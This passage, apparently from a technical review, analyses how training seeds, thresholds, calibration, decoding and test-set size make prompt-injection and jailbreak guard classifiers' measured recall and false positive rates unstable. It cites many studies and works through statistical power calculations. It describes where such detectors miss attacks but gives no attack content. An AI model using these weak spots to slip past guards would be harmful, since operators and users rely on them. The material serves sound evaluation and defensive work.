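(DistilBERT's 8.2 for all hard-benign prompts does not fit with the two rows above it, because a weighted average cannot vary more than the more variable of its parts.)

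On the public hard-benign prompts, DeBERTa's false positive rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across seeds, equivalent to about 46 of the 872 prompts. That is about 40 times the standard deviation on familiar prompts, partly because the rate there is close to zero and has little room to vary. The most extreme case was DistilBERT on harmless legal texts, with a false positive rate of 25.4% and a standard deviation of 19.8 points.

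The unstable thresholds explain little of the variation in false positive rates between runs. When each DeBERTa run used its own chosen threshold, the false positive rate on the public prompts was 32.8 ± 6.4%, compared with 31.4 ± 5.3% at a threshold of 0.5. The difference is small because few prompts have intermediate scores. In the DeBERTa run with seed 42, 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts scored at most 0.1 and 32.1% scored at least 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the decision on only about 75 of the 1,472. With the chosen thresholds, F1 is tightly clustered, but a standard deviation of 6.4 points in the false positive rate is not small, although Shire and Kim describe the pairs of F1 and false positive rate as tightly clustered. Most of this variation comes from differences in which harmless prompts each run scores near 1.

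Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for every run to see whether a better one would solve the problem. No run reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while keeping the false positive rate on the public hard-benign prompts at or below 10%. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false positive rate averaged 22.6 ± 5.8% for DeBERTa and 27.7 ± 9.9% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for logistic regression. DeBERTa's best seed reached 15.0% and its worst 31.1%, about twice as high. These figures are optimistic because the search used the test labels, which a developer would not have.

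### What recalibration can repair

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logit ln(p / (1 − p)) of every score by a constant T fitted on validation data. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5.

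Shire and Kim fitted temperatures of T = 2.02 ± 0.07 for DeBERTa and 1.82 ± 0.06 for DistilBERT, so every run was overconfident to about the same degree. Differences in overconfidence therefore can't explain thresholds as far apart as 0.01 and 0.904. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error on familiar data from 1.1% to 0.5%, but it didn't change the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number keeps its sign and so can't move a score across 0.5.

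For the same reason, temperature scaling would not remove the difference between runs A and B. Subtracting ln 4 from run B's logits would, and so would raising its threshold to 0.8. Neither step can fix the false alarms on hard-benign prompts, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can move a harmless prompt below the threshold only if every attack with a lower score also falls below it. The differences between seeds in the lowest attainable rate are also differences in ranking, so recalibration would not remove them.

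New training data can change the ranking. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts containing security language and repeated all ten training runs. On the hard-benign prompts written for the benchmark, which the added prompts closely resembled, DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1 ± 8.6% to 0.1 ± 0.2% across seeds. On prompts from public sources, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but a paired test across the five seeds gave p = 0.13, so the improvement could be seed variation.

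Poor calibration is also common in guards based on large language models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine such guards on 12 datasets. For the six that could judge prompts, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. The problem persists in newer guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and finds that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in its comparison, makes many more errors with over 90% confidence. Each released guard is a single checkpoint, so these studies don't show how much calibration would change with another seed.

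### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

Attacks are rare in most real traffic, so most flagged prompts can be false alarms even when the false positive rate is low. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 7.0% of the prompts that PIDS-Bench's DeBERTa flags at its chosen thresholds would be attacks. Deployers therefore need to know the recall at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

That figure depends on very few examples. *PVDetector* (2026), a study of injection attacks on specialised agents, set its thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1% using 100 harmless queries, so a single query could decide the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 harmless prompts, the share of future harmless prompts that score above it has a 95% range of 0.03% to 3.6%, even if they come from the same source. With 1,000 prompts and the threshold at the tenth-highest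 score, the range is 0.5% to 1.7%. Both ranges are for one fixed checkpoint, so they don't include any effect of the seed.

AUROC is steadier than the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate because it averages over every pair of one attack and one harmless prompt. If a new seed moves one of 384 harmless prompts from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC falls by at most 1/384, or 0.26 percentage points. The same change can raise the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and the classifier then misses any attacks that scored between the old threshold and the new one.

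*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports both measures. The results below are for a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on 694 prompts. They are given in percent, with the number of false alarms that a 1% limit allows.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | False alarms allowed | AUROC | Recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 40 | 0 | 98.6 ± 0.6 | 74.4 ± 11.9 |
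| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 3 | 85.4 ± 2.4 | 33.7 ± 0.4 |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 339 | 3 | 87.8 ± 12.2 | 35.2 ± 19.2 |
| Standard injection benchmark | 1,993 | 19 | 81.5 ± 3.6 | 9.8 ± 5.3 |

Recall at a 1% false positive rate varies more than AUROC on three of the four test sets. On familiar data, its standard deviation is about 20 times that of AUROC, and just one of the 40 harmless prompts determines the threshold. The test set in the second row is the exception, but that may be luck, since there were only three runs.

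These deviations combine the effects of seeds and data, because they come from three different splits. The training and validation prompts changed each time, and in the first row the test prompts changed too. Some detectors with good overall rankings do badly at strict false positive limits, probably because a few harmless prompts rank above many of the attacks. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration instead, but they read recall at a 1% false positive rate directly off the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the prompts, so recalibration could not have improved it.

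Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors on the outputs of software tools that AI agents use. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. Liu's confidence intervals come from resampling the test examples, with one checkpoint per detector, so they don't measure variation between seeds. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless examples used for testing, which favours the detectors. The benchmark where PIGuard caught 2.1% has only 585 harmless outputs, so the 1% limit allows five false positives.

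A threshold set on one group of harmless prompts may produce a different false positive rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts. The jailbreak detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the host model. On Llama 3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over twelve kinds of jailbreak, but with thresholds set on real users' prompts, its mean recall was 74.2% at a 5% false positive limit and 17.4% at a 1% limit.

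MTK's seed also selects the test attacks, so Tehabsim and colleagues ran another experiment, changing only the stored reference prompts. On Mistral, recall for suffix jailbreaks still ranged from 0% to 100%, so the choice of attacks did not cause the wide range. They caution that, in general, the variation between reference sets did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

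Some guards leave operators almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. In the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1. If 3% of harmless prompts share the top score, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so the operator can't set a false positive rate of 1%. When false positives were limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

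### What to report for each seed

The same problem occurs in network intrusion detection. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested two systems that set their threshold on a random sample of validation data. Over ten seeds per dataset, the same system detected different attack campaigns from run to run. The paper recommends choosing the validation set once and publishing the selection rule, the validation data and the final threshold. If random selection is unavoidable, it recommends reporting how much every measure that depends on the threshold varies across seeds.

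For a guard model, the following figures would let readers tell a changed ranking from a changed threshold.

| Report for each seed | What a difference between seeds means |
|---|---|
| AUROC on each test set | The ranking has changed, and recalibration won't help |
| Chosen threshold, with the selection rule and validation data | The scores have shifted, or many thresholds were nearly tied |
| Recall by attack type at the frozen threshold | Some seeds miss attacks that others catch |
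| False positive rate on familiar and on difficult harmless prompts, at the same threshold | Users would get more false alarms from some checkpoints |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate, with the number of harmless prompts | The highest-scoring harmless prompts have changed |

Evaluators should set the threshold for the last row using harmless prompts that are not in the test set, and record the false positive rate it actually produces. Averages over seeds are useful for most of these measures but not for the threshold. DeBERTa's mean threshold in PIDS-Bench was 0.324, which none of the five runs used.

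## Separating seed variance from other noise

Retraining with a new seed changes the score a recipe gets, but so would a fresh sample of test prompts or a different choice of unfamiliar datasets. Some guard models write their verdicts as text and choose the words partly at random, and even a fixed checkpoint can produce slightly different scores on different hardware. To measure one source of variation, a researcher repeats the step that introduces it and holds the others fixed.

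| Source of noise | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Training seed | Retrain, then test on the same prompts |
| Finite test set | Draw new prompts from the same source |
| Choice of unfamiliar datasets | Test the same checkpoints on further datasets |
| Random decoding | Run the same checkpoint on the same prompts again |
| Numerical differences | Run it again with another batch size, number format or GPU |

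Published spreads across seeds often combine several sources of variation. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of probes that judge whether a language model's answers are correct, the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.01 for transfers within a domain but about 0.20 for transfers between datasets in two of the models. The study's three seeds also determined which examples went into the training and test sets, so training alone may not explain the 0.20. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) better isolates the effect of training. It uses a fixed benchmark and a model that always picks the most likely next word, so any spread comes from the seed. That spread was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

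### Flipped verdicts and lasting differences

Even a clean measurement of this kind combines two effects. Suppose many runs of one recipe judge the same n prompts, and let p be the share of runs that label a given prompt correctly. If p is 0 or 1, the seed makes no difference to that prompt. If p is 0.5, the prompt is a coin toss. When the tosses are independent, most of them cancel out, but on a finite test set they still give accuracy a variance across runs of

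(average of p(1 − p)) / n.

Some of the measured variance between runs comes from having a limited number of test examples, and this part shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. The rest would persist even on an infinite test set, because some runs really are better than others on the kind of prompt being tested.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, turns this into an estimator. If V is the variance of test accuracy across runs, then

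lasting variance = n / (n − 1) × [V − (average of p(1 − p)) / n].

With 1,000 prompts and an average p(1 − p) of 0.04, flips alone produce a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. The lasting part is then 0.3 points if the measured standard deviation is 0.7 points, and 2.9 points if it is 3.

With only K runs, the observed shares give too low an estimate of p(1 − p) on average, and multiplying by K / (K − 1) corrects this. The corrected estimate of the flipping part is fairly precise even with few runs, because it averages over many prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs on 100 questions and found that a question-level estimate had about 500 times less variance than one based on the five overall scores. But Wang cautions that the two estimates agree only when the randomness acts on each question separately, which a training seed does not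 do. V therefore remains very uncertain with three or five runs, and the estimated lasting variance can even be negative, which means the variance is too small to detect.

In the largest experiment, Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 0.149 percentage points. It would have been 0.145 if results had varied independently from photo to photo. Differences between runs that would persist on new test photos had a standard deviation of 0.033. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test photos beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points. After four epochs, the standard deviation of the persistent differences was 0.52, compared with 0.56 for test accuracy overall, so undertrained runs did differ in quality.

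Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase task. The middle column below follows from the other two.

| | Standard deviation on the test set | Part from flips | Lasting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Flips contribute almost the same amount of variance in BERT-base and BERT-large, but the variance of the lasting part is about 100 times larger for BERT-large, the model known for failed runs. For BERT-base, most of the apparent difference between seeds would disappear on a larger test set. The 15% of its seeds that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

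### Why much of the spread is harmless on familiar data

Flips do not mean that training went wrong. Jordan shows that they follow from a kind of calibration that repeated runs usually have on familiar data: of the prompts that 30% of runs call harmful, about 30% are harmful. Let q be the share of runs that call a prompt harmful. Among prompts with the same q, a share q is harmful, and 1 − q of the runs get these wrong. The other 1 − q are harmless, and q of the runs get these wrong. The average error is therefore 2q(1 − q), while p(1 − p) equals q(1 − q) in both cases, or half the error. This gives

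variance from flips ≈ error rate / 2n.

Jordan tested the formula on 511 binary classification tasks made from CIFAR-10, and its predictions closely matched the measured spread (R² = 0.996). For a guard with a 5% error rate on 1,000 familiar prompts, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across seeds, even if every checkpoint is equally good. A developer who wants the best average performance can ignore a spread of that size.

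### Whether it is harmless on unfamiliar data

The calibration argument is much weaker after a distribution shift. Akhi's runs labelled most encoded attacks harmless, so a large majority of runs could agree on the wrong label. Jordan tested the other half of the argument, that lasting differences are small, by training 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and applying the estimator to five test sets.

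| Test images | Lasting standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photos | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photos collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, including many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The lasting part is five to eight times as large on the three shifted sets as on familiar photos. On sketches it is 0.257 points, so a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracy differs by more than a point. A run's luck on one shifted set is also a poor predictor of its luck on another. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch explain 14% of the variation in scores on ImageNet-R, which has similar images, but only 0.1% of the variation on ObjectNet. Jordan relates the result to an analysis of logistic regression in which predictions outside the range of the training data depend more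 on the starting weights, much like those of the guard with two features.

For guard models, we can use published averages to calculate the most that independent flips could contribute, because the average of p(1 − p) can't exceed a(1 − a), where a is mean accuracy. For Akhi's full-size classifier, calculating this limit separately for attacks and harmless prompts shows that flips contribute at most 1.2 points to the 3.3-point standard deviation. Prompts that changed together must therefore contribute at least 3.1 points (the contributions add as squares). On Shire and Kim's hard-benign prompts from public sources, flips contribute at most 1.6 points to the 5.3-point standard deviation in DeBERTa's false positive rate. These standard deviations come from only three and five runs, respectively, but even the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals, 1.7 and 3.2 points, are above the limits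 for flips.

The argument that seed variance is mostly harmless therefore does not extend to these two tests. But "lasting" has a narrow meaning here, because the estimator treats prompts as independent draws from one source. If a seed changes the verdict on a whole template in Akhi's test, the estimator counts the change as lasting. The change would persist with more prompts from the same templates, but it might average out over new templates.

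### What more seeds cannot remove

All the runs in such an experiment face the same test prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusually easy, every seed's score is too high, and so is the average. For a single run, the variance from the finite test set splits into two parts:

a(1 − a) / n = (variance of p) / n + (average of p(1 − p)) / n.

Averaging over many seeds removes the variance due to seeds but not the variance due to which prompts were sampled. With 1,000 prompts, a mean accuracy of 80% and an average p(1 − p) of 0.04, where p is the probability that a randomly seeded classifier gets a given prompt right, prompt sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

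Shire and Kim report a bootstrap interval next to the seed standard deviation. To calculate it, they redraw the test prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. For released detectors with only one checkpoint, they can measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

Both the formula and an ordinary bootstrap assume independent prompts. If prompts come in groups of m that share a template, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, n prompts carry about as much information as

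n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Akhi's 300 encoded attacks come in groups of about ten. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 55 independent prompts, and with ρ = 1 only 30.

Correlation between prompts matters most when a test finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 299 independent prompts has a less than 5% chance of finding no failures. If the prompts come from 30 templates, and all prompts from the same template succeed or fail together, that chance is 74%.

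The effect of the correction depends on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without it on results from Anthropic's models. The corrected error was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 prompts derived from 1,452 descriptions of harm, but grouping the prompts by description barely changed its main result.

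*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) accounts for variation across both exam templates and repeated training. It tests a self-trained language model on 889 items from 25 templates. With errors clustered by template, the third round of training brought a clear gain in only one of four separately trained lineages. The average over all four lineages on a fresh exam was more informative, showing a gain of 2.9 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.0 that allows for variation in both templates and lineages.

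A confidence interval can also omit variation from training. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates its interval by resampling 20 recorded sessions of a computer-using agent, which it uses to test a probe that detects prompt injections. The paper lists sources of variation that the interval omits, including retraining the probe, splitting the data differently and using other templates.

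Prompts from the same dataset tend to be alike, as prompts from the same template are. Fomin found an average text similarity of 0.635 within datasets and 0.545 across them. Running more seeds or adding more HarmBench prompts would therefore not show how a guard performs on AdvBench. Averaging over datasets, as Stacey and colleagues did, reduces the uncertainty about performance on other datasets only if the average includes enough datasets.

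### Random decoding

A guard that writes its verdict as text may give different answers to the same prompt. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) ran each guard two to six times per dataset, at its recommended settings or, if it had none, at a temperature of 0.6. The weights stayed the same between runs, so none of the spread comes from the training seed. The table gives standard deviations of F1 in points.

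| Guard | Six safety datasets | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.07–0.54 | 0.41 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 0.11–0.77 | 1.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.34–1.85 | 18.59 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.53–1.85 | 5.70 |
| NemoGuard | 1.50–7.71 | 9.22 |
| ShieldGemma | 5.33–11.23 | 11.91 |

DynaBench tests whether a chatbot has followed rules that its operator wrote, such as a ban on offering discounts. Only DynaGuard was trained on such rules, and the other five guards were all least consistent on this benchmark, so repeated evaluations can also vary more on unfamiliar tasks. WildGuard's 18.59 is too large to be ordinary decoding noise. If the verdicts on DynaBench's 543 test conversations varied independently, accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 2.1 points. F1 can vary somewhat more than accuracy, but for it to vary this much, many verdicts must have changed together.

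Miller recommends averaging several answers per question or, when the answer is a single word, using that word's probability instead of sampling it. The second method eliminates decoding noise and suits guards whose first word is the verdict. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can turn a random error into a fixed one. If a guard writes "unsafe" 60% of the time for a harmless prompt, it will be wrong every time at temperature zero. An operator who will deploy the guard at temperature zero should still test it at that setting.

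A safety judge that gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt may still change that verdict when the prompt changes slightly. *Jagged Judges* (2026) added a random 64-character string to a judge's instructions and told the judge to ignore it. At temperature zero, this changed the output about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Meaningful changes in wording can have a much larger effect. When Fomin told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a security analyst, its recall on indirect injections rose from 11.0% to 93.0%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

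The differences between seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) include both training and decoding noise. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds per dataset, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B after four epochs, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. The model generated its responses at a temperature of 0.7, so decoding contributed to the range.

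A range of 0.09 is wide for 440 requests. If the model had the same 77.5% chance of fulfilling each request, independently of the others, five scores would span that much about once in 80 tries. Differences in difficulty between requests would make such a range even rarer. But this is the widest range among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it is only moderate evidence on its own of a lasting difference between seeds. The study measured chat models' answers, not a guard's accuracy, and is relevant to guards mainly because it shows how to separate seed variance from sampling noise. Fraser and colleagues also tested every checkpoint at temperature zero and ran some checkpoints five times at temperature 0.7.

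### Numerical differences at inference

A probe does not sample its output at random, but its input can change slightly with the batch size (how many texts the GPU processes together) and the number format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes on activations from three language models to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, then ran them with other batch sizes and formats.

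When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points. When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% of verdicts changed, almost all of them on answers whose wording had changed. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a new batch size changed the model's twentieth token in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed on 12.9% of the answers whose wording had changed, but on only 0.15% of the rest. In the more precise float32 format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

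Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy because gains and losses nearly cancelled. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. An evaluator can avoid the larger effect by saving the generated answers and giving every probe the same text.

For guards that screen prompts, numerical noise therefore looks negligible compared with the seed differences in the experiments by Akhi and by Shire and Kim. But Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study doesn't measure seed variance itself. It also covers two fairly easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to numerical noise because they work at low false positive rates on harder inputs.

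### A crossed design

An evaluator can estimate several sources of noise at once by having every checkpoint judge every prompt in several unfamiliar datasets. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to analyse such crossed designs with generalizability theory, which assigns a variance component to each source and to each combination of sources. The paper applies the method to language models that grade language learners, but it also works for guards.

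| Component | What a large value means | To reduce its effect, add |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Some checkpoints are better on every dataset | Seeds |
| Datasets | Some datasets are harder for every checkpoint | Datasets |
| Seeds × datasets | The best checkpoint depends on the dataset | Seeds or datasets |
| Prompts within datasets | Some prompts are harder for every checkpoint | Prompts, from new templates |
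| Seeds × prompts | Individual verdicts flip between checkpoints | Seeds or prompts |
| Repeats | Decoding or rounding changes the verdict | Repeated evaluations |

Separating the last two components requires evaluating each checkpoint at least twice on the same prompts. If a guard gives identical verdicts each time, the repeat component is zero.

The seed components come from a table of scores with one row per seed and one column per dataset. Subtracting the row mean and column mean from each score, then adding back the overall mean, gives that score's residual. With S seeds and D datasets, the interaction variance M is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (S − 1)(D − 1). M still includes variance from flips, so the seeds × datasets component is M minus the average of p(1 − p) / n. The seed component is the variance of the row means minus M / D.

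Muhamad and Sari's four HateBERT runs trained on SBIC, for example, scored 84.7, 84.5, 84.5 and 83.9 on familiar data, and 62.7, 58.4, 58.6 and 62.8 on IHC. The variance of the row means is 1.39 and M is 3.37, so the seed component is 1.39 − 3.37 / 2 = −0.30, which counts as zero. These runs give no sign that any seed was better overall. The spread comes from seeds that did relatively better on one dataset than on the other, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points including flips. Four seeds and two datasets are too few for a firm estimate.

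Which variance components count as error depends on the claim being made. Differences between datasets are not error if an operator cares only about the datasets in the test. But if those datasets represent all unfamiliar attacks, a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets leaves a standard error of 5 points in the average of four, however many seeds are run. For ranking checkpoints, only components that can change their order matter, so difficulty shared by all checkpoints can be ignored.

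*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this analysis to five language models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software that organises a model's work). The models × benchmarks component made up about 58.8% of the random variance, so a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper then estimated that a larger test, with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, would distinguish the models with a reliability of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval around this estimate ran from 0 to 0.88, because four benchmarks are too few to estimate precisely how much benchmarks vary.

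## What a single-run comparison shows and how many runs are needed

If a paper reports 80% accuracy for one guard model and 77% for another, readers can take this as a claim about the two checkpoints or about the recipes used to train them. Testing on enough prompts is sufficient to compare the checkpoints, but comparing the recipes also requires repeated training runs with different seeds.

### Checkpoints and recipes

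*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes claims about trained models from claims about training methods. It examines statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, only for trained models, because researchers had published too little about how results vary between training runs.

The standard test for two checkpoints that judge the same prompts is McNemar's. It ignores the prompts that both get right or both get wrong. If only the first checkpoint is right on b prompts and only the second on c prompts, the test statistic is

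χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Akhi, for example, tested two versions of ProtectAI's classifier on the same 1,229 prompts, and they made about 79 and 259 errors. Akhi does not report how many errors they shared, but the statistic is lowest if they shared none: 180² / 338 = 96. If the prompts came in groups of ten that a classifier always gets right or wrong together, it would still be about 9.6. The newer checkpoint is therefore better on prompts like these. On 60 injections from a public dataset, however, it caught 22 and the older version caught 25.

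Detecting a small lead between two models requires a large test set. In an example from Card and colleagues, one model leads by 2 points and the two agree on 90% of the items. A significance test detects this lead about 25% of the time with 500 items and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. With 500 items, the significant results also exaggerate the lead by a factor of 1.9 on average, because only an unusually large observed lead reaches significance.

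A significant difference between single runs of two recipes does not show that the recipes differ, because two runs of the same recipe can also differ significantly. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) trained 86 copies of a system for finding names in text, changing only the seed. The best run had an F1 of 91.00% and the worst had 89.99%, a significant difference (p < 0.0001) even after correcting for the number of seeds.

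### How often single runs rank two recipes wrongly

Suppose recipe A is better than recipe B by Δ points on average, and the scores of both follow a normal distribution across seeds with standard deviation σ. The difference between one run of A and one run of B then has mean Δ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². Single runs rank the recipes wrongly when this difference is negative, which has probability

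Φ(−Δ / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the true difference equals one seed standard deviation, single runs pick the wrong recipe 24% of the time. The difference has to be about 2.3σ before that chance falls to 5%. If the recipes have different standard deviations, √(σ_A² + σ_B²) replaces √2 σ.

Reimers and Gurevych found a published ranking that was probably wrong. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21% for their system and claimed a significant improvement over the 90.94% scored by Lample and colleagues' system. Reimers and Gurevych ran Ma and Hovy's system 86 times and Lample's 41 times. The median scores were 90.64% for Ma and Hovy's system and 90.81% for Lample's, which reverses the published ranking. The standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.18 points. If the true difference equals the difference in medians, comparing a single run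 of each system would rank them wrongly about 28% of the time. Ma and Hovy's published score was higher than all 86 reruns, so a lucky seed may not fully explain it.

### Runs needed for 80% power

Averaging n runs of each recipe reduces the standard error of the difference to σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of this, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

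Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

n ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

Halving the difference a study must detect therefore quadruples the number of runs it needs. The formula treats σ as known. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, needs about one more run per recipe, and the table includes that extra run.

| Example | σ | Δ | Single runs rank wrongly | Runs per recipe |
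|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of Akhi's full-size model | 3.3 | 3 | 26% | 20 |
| Spread of Akhi's smallest model | 10.2 | 5 | 36% | 66 |
| A very stable guard | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02% | 3 |

For the stable guard, the formula gives less than one run. A single run of each recipe would almost always rank them correctly, but a researcher could not know that σ is 0.2 without the three runs used to estimate it.

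Simulations give similar numbers. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and results often vary widely between seeds. They simulated 10,000 comparisons for each combination of run count and true difference. The table gives the share in which a t-test detected the difference. (They stopped at ten runs for differences of 2σ.)

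| Runs per recipe | Δ = 0.5σ | Δ = σ | Δ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | – |

With three runs per recipe, the number used in several of the guard studies, a comparison misses a true difference of one standard deviation about five times in six. When it does detect the difference, the estimate is typically more than twice the true size, because an observed difference must be about 2.3 times the measured standard deviation to be significant.

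### How precisely a few runs measure σ

The sample-size formula needs a value for σ, and a few runs provide only a rough one. If scores are normal and s is the standard deviation of n runs, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for σ therefore runs from

s√((n − 1)/χ²_high) to s√((n − 1)/χ²_low),

where χ²_low and χ²_high cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of that distribution. For three runs they are 0.051 and 7.38, which gives the first interval in the table. The number of runs needed depends on σ², which makes it even more uncertain. The last column applies the formula to a measured standard deviation of 3.3 points and a target difference of 3, where taking the measurement at face value gives 19 runs.

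| Runs used to measure σ | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of s | Runs per recipe that σ might require |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52–6.3 | 5–750 |
| 5 | 0.60–2.9 | 7–160 |
| 10 | 0.69–1.8 | 9–63 |
| 20 | 0.76–1.5 | 11–41 |

Small samples also tend to give estimates of the standard deviation that are too low. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) report in *How Many Random Seeds?* that the average estimate from five runs is 6% below the true value, and that an estimate 40% too low is only about one standard deviation from that average. In one of their examples, a 40% underestimate reduces the planned number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend a pilot study of at least 20 runs, followed by more runs than the sample-size calculation prescribes.

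### Re-analysing the DeBERTa study

Akhi used three runs per setting to test the effects of model size, the amount of training data, and examples of the withheld attack types. Welch's t-test, which allows the two standard deviations to differ, can be calculated from the published means and standard deviations:

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

| Comparison | Mean accuracies | Difference | t | 95% interval |
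|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model against full-size | 80.4 and 75.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | −18 to 28 |
| 25% of the training data against 50% | 76.2 and 72.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | −1 to 9 |
| 24 added attack examples against none | 96.5 and 66.7 | 29.8 | 9.0 | 20 to 39 |
| 24 added examples against 120 | 96.5 and 95.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −6 to 8 |

Adding 24 examples has such a large effect that three runs are enough to establish it (p ≈ 0.001). The two test sets differ slightly because the added examples came out of the test data, but 24 prompts out of 898 cannot account for a 30-point difference. The other three comparisons are inconclusive. Model size may still matter, because its interval includes a large advantage in either direction, but three runs were too few to measure its effect.

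Akhi bases the conclusions about model size and training data on whether ranges of one standard deviation around each mean overlap. With three runs per setting, this rule happens to work fairly well, because the ranges stop overlapping when t reaches about 2.4, close to the usual threshold of 2.8. But the rule does not depend on the number of runs. With 20 runs per setting, a difference of one standard deviation gives t = 3.2, which is clearly significant even though the ranges overlap by half.

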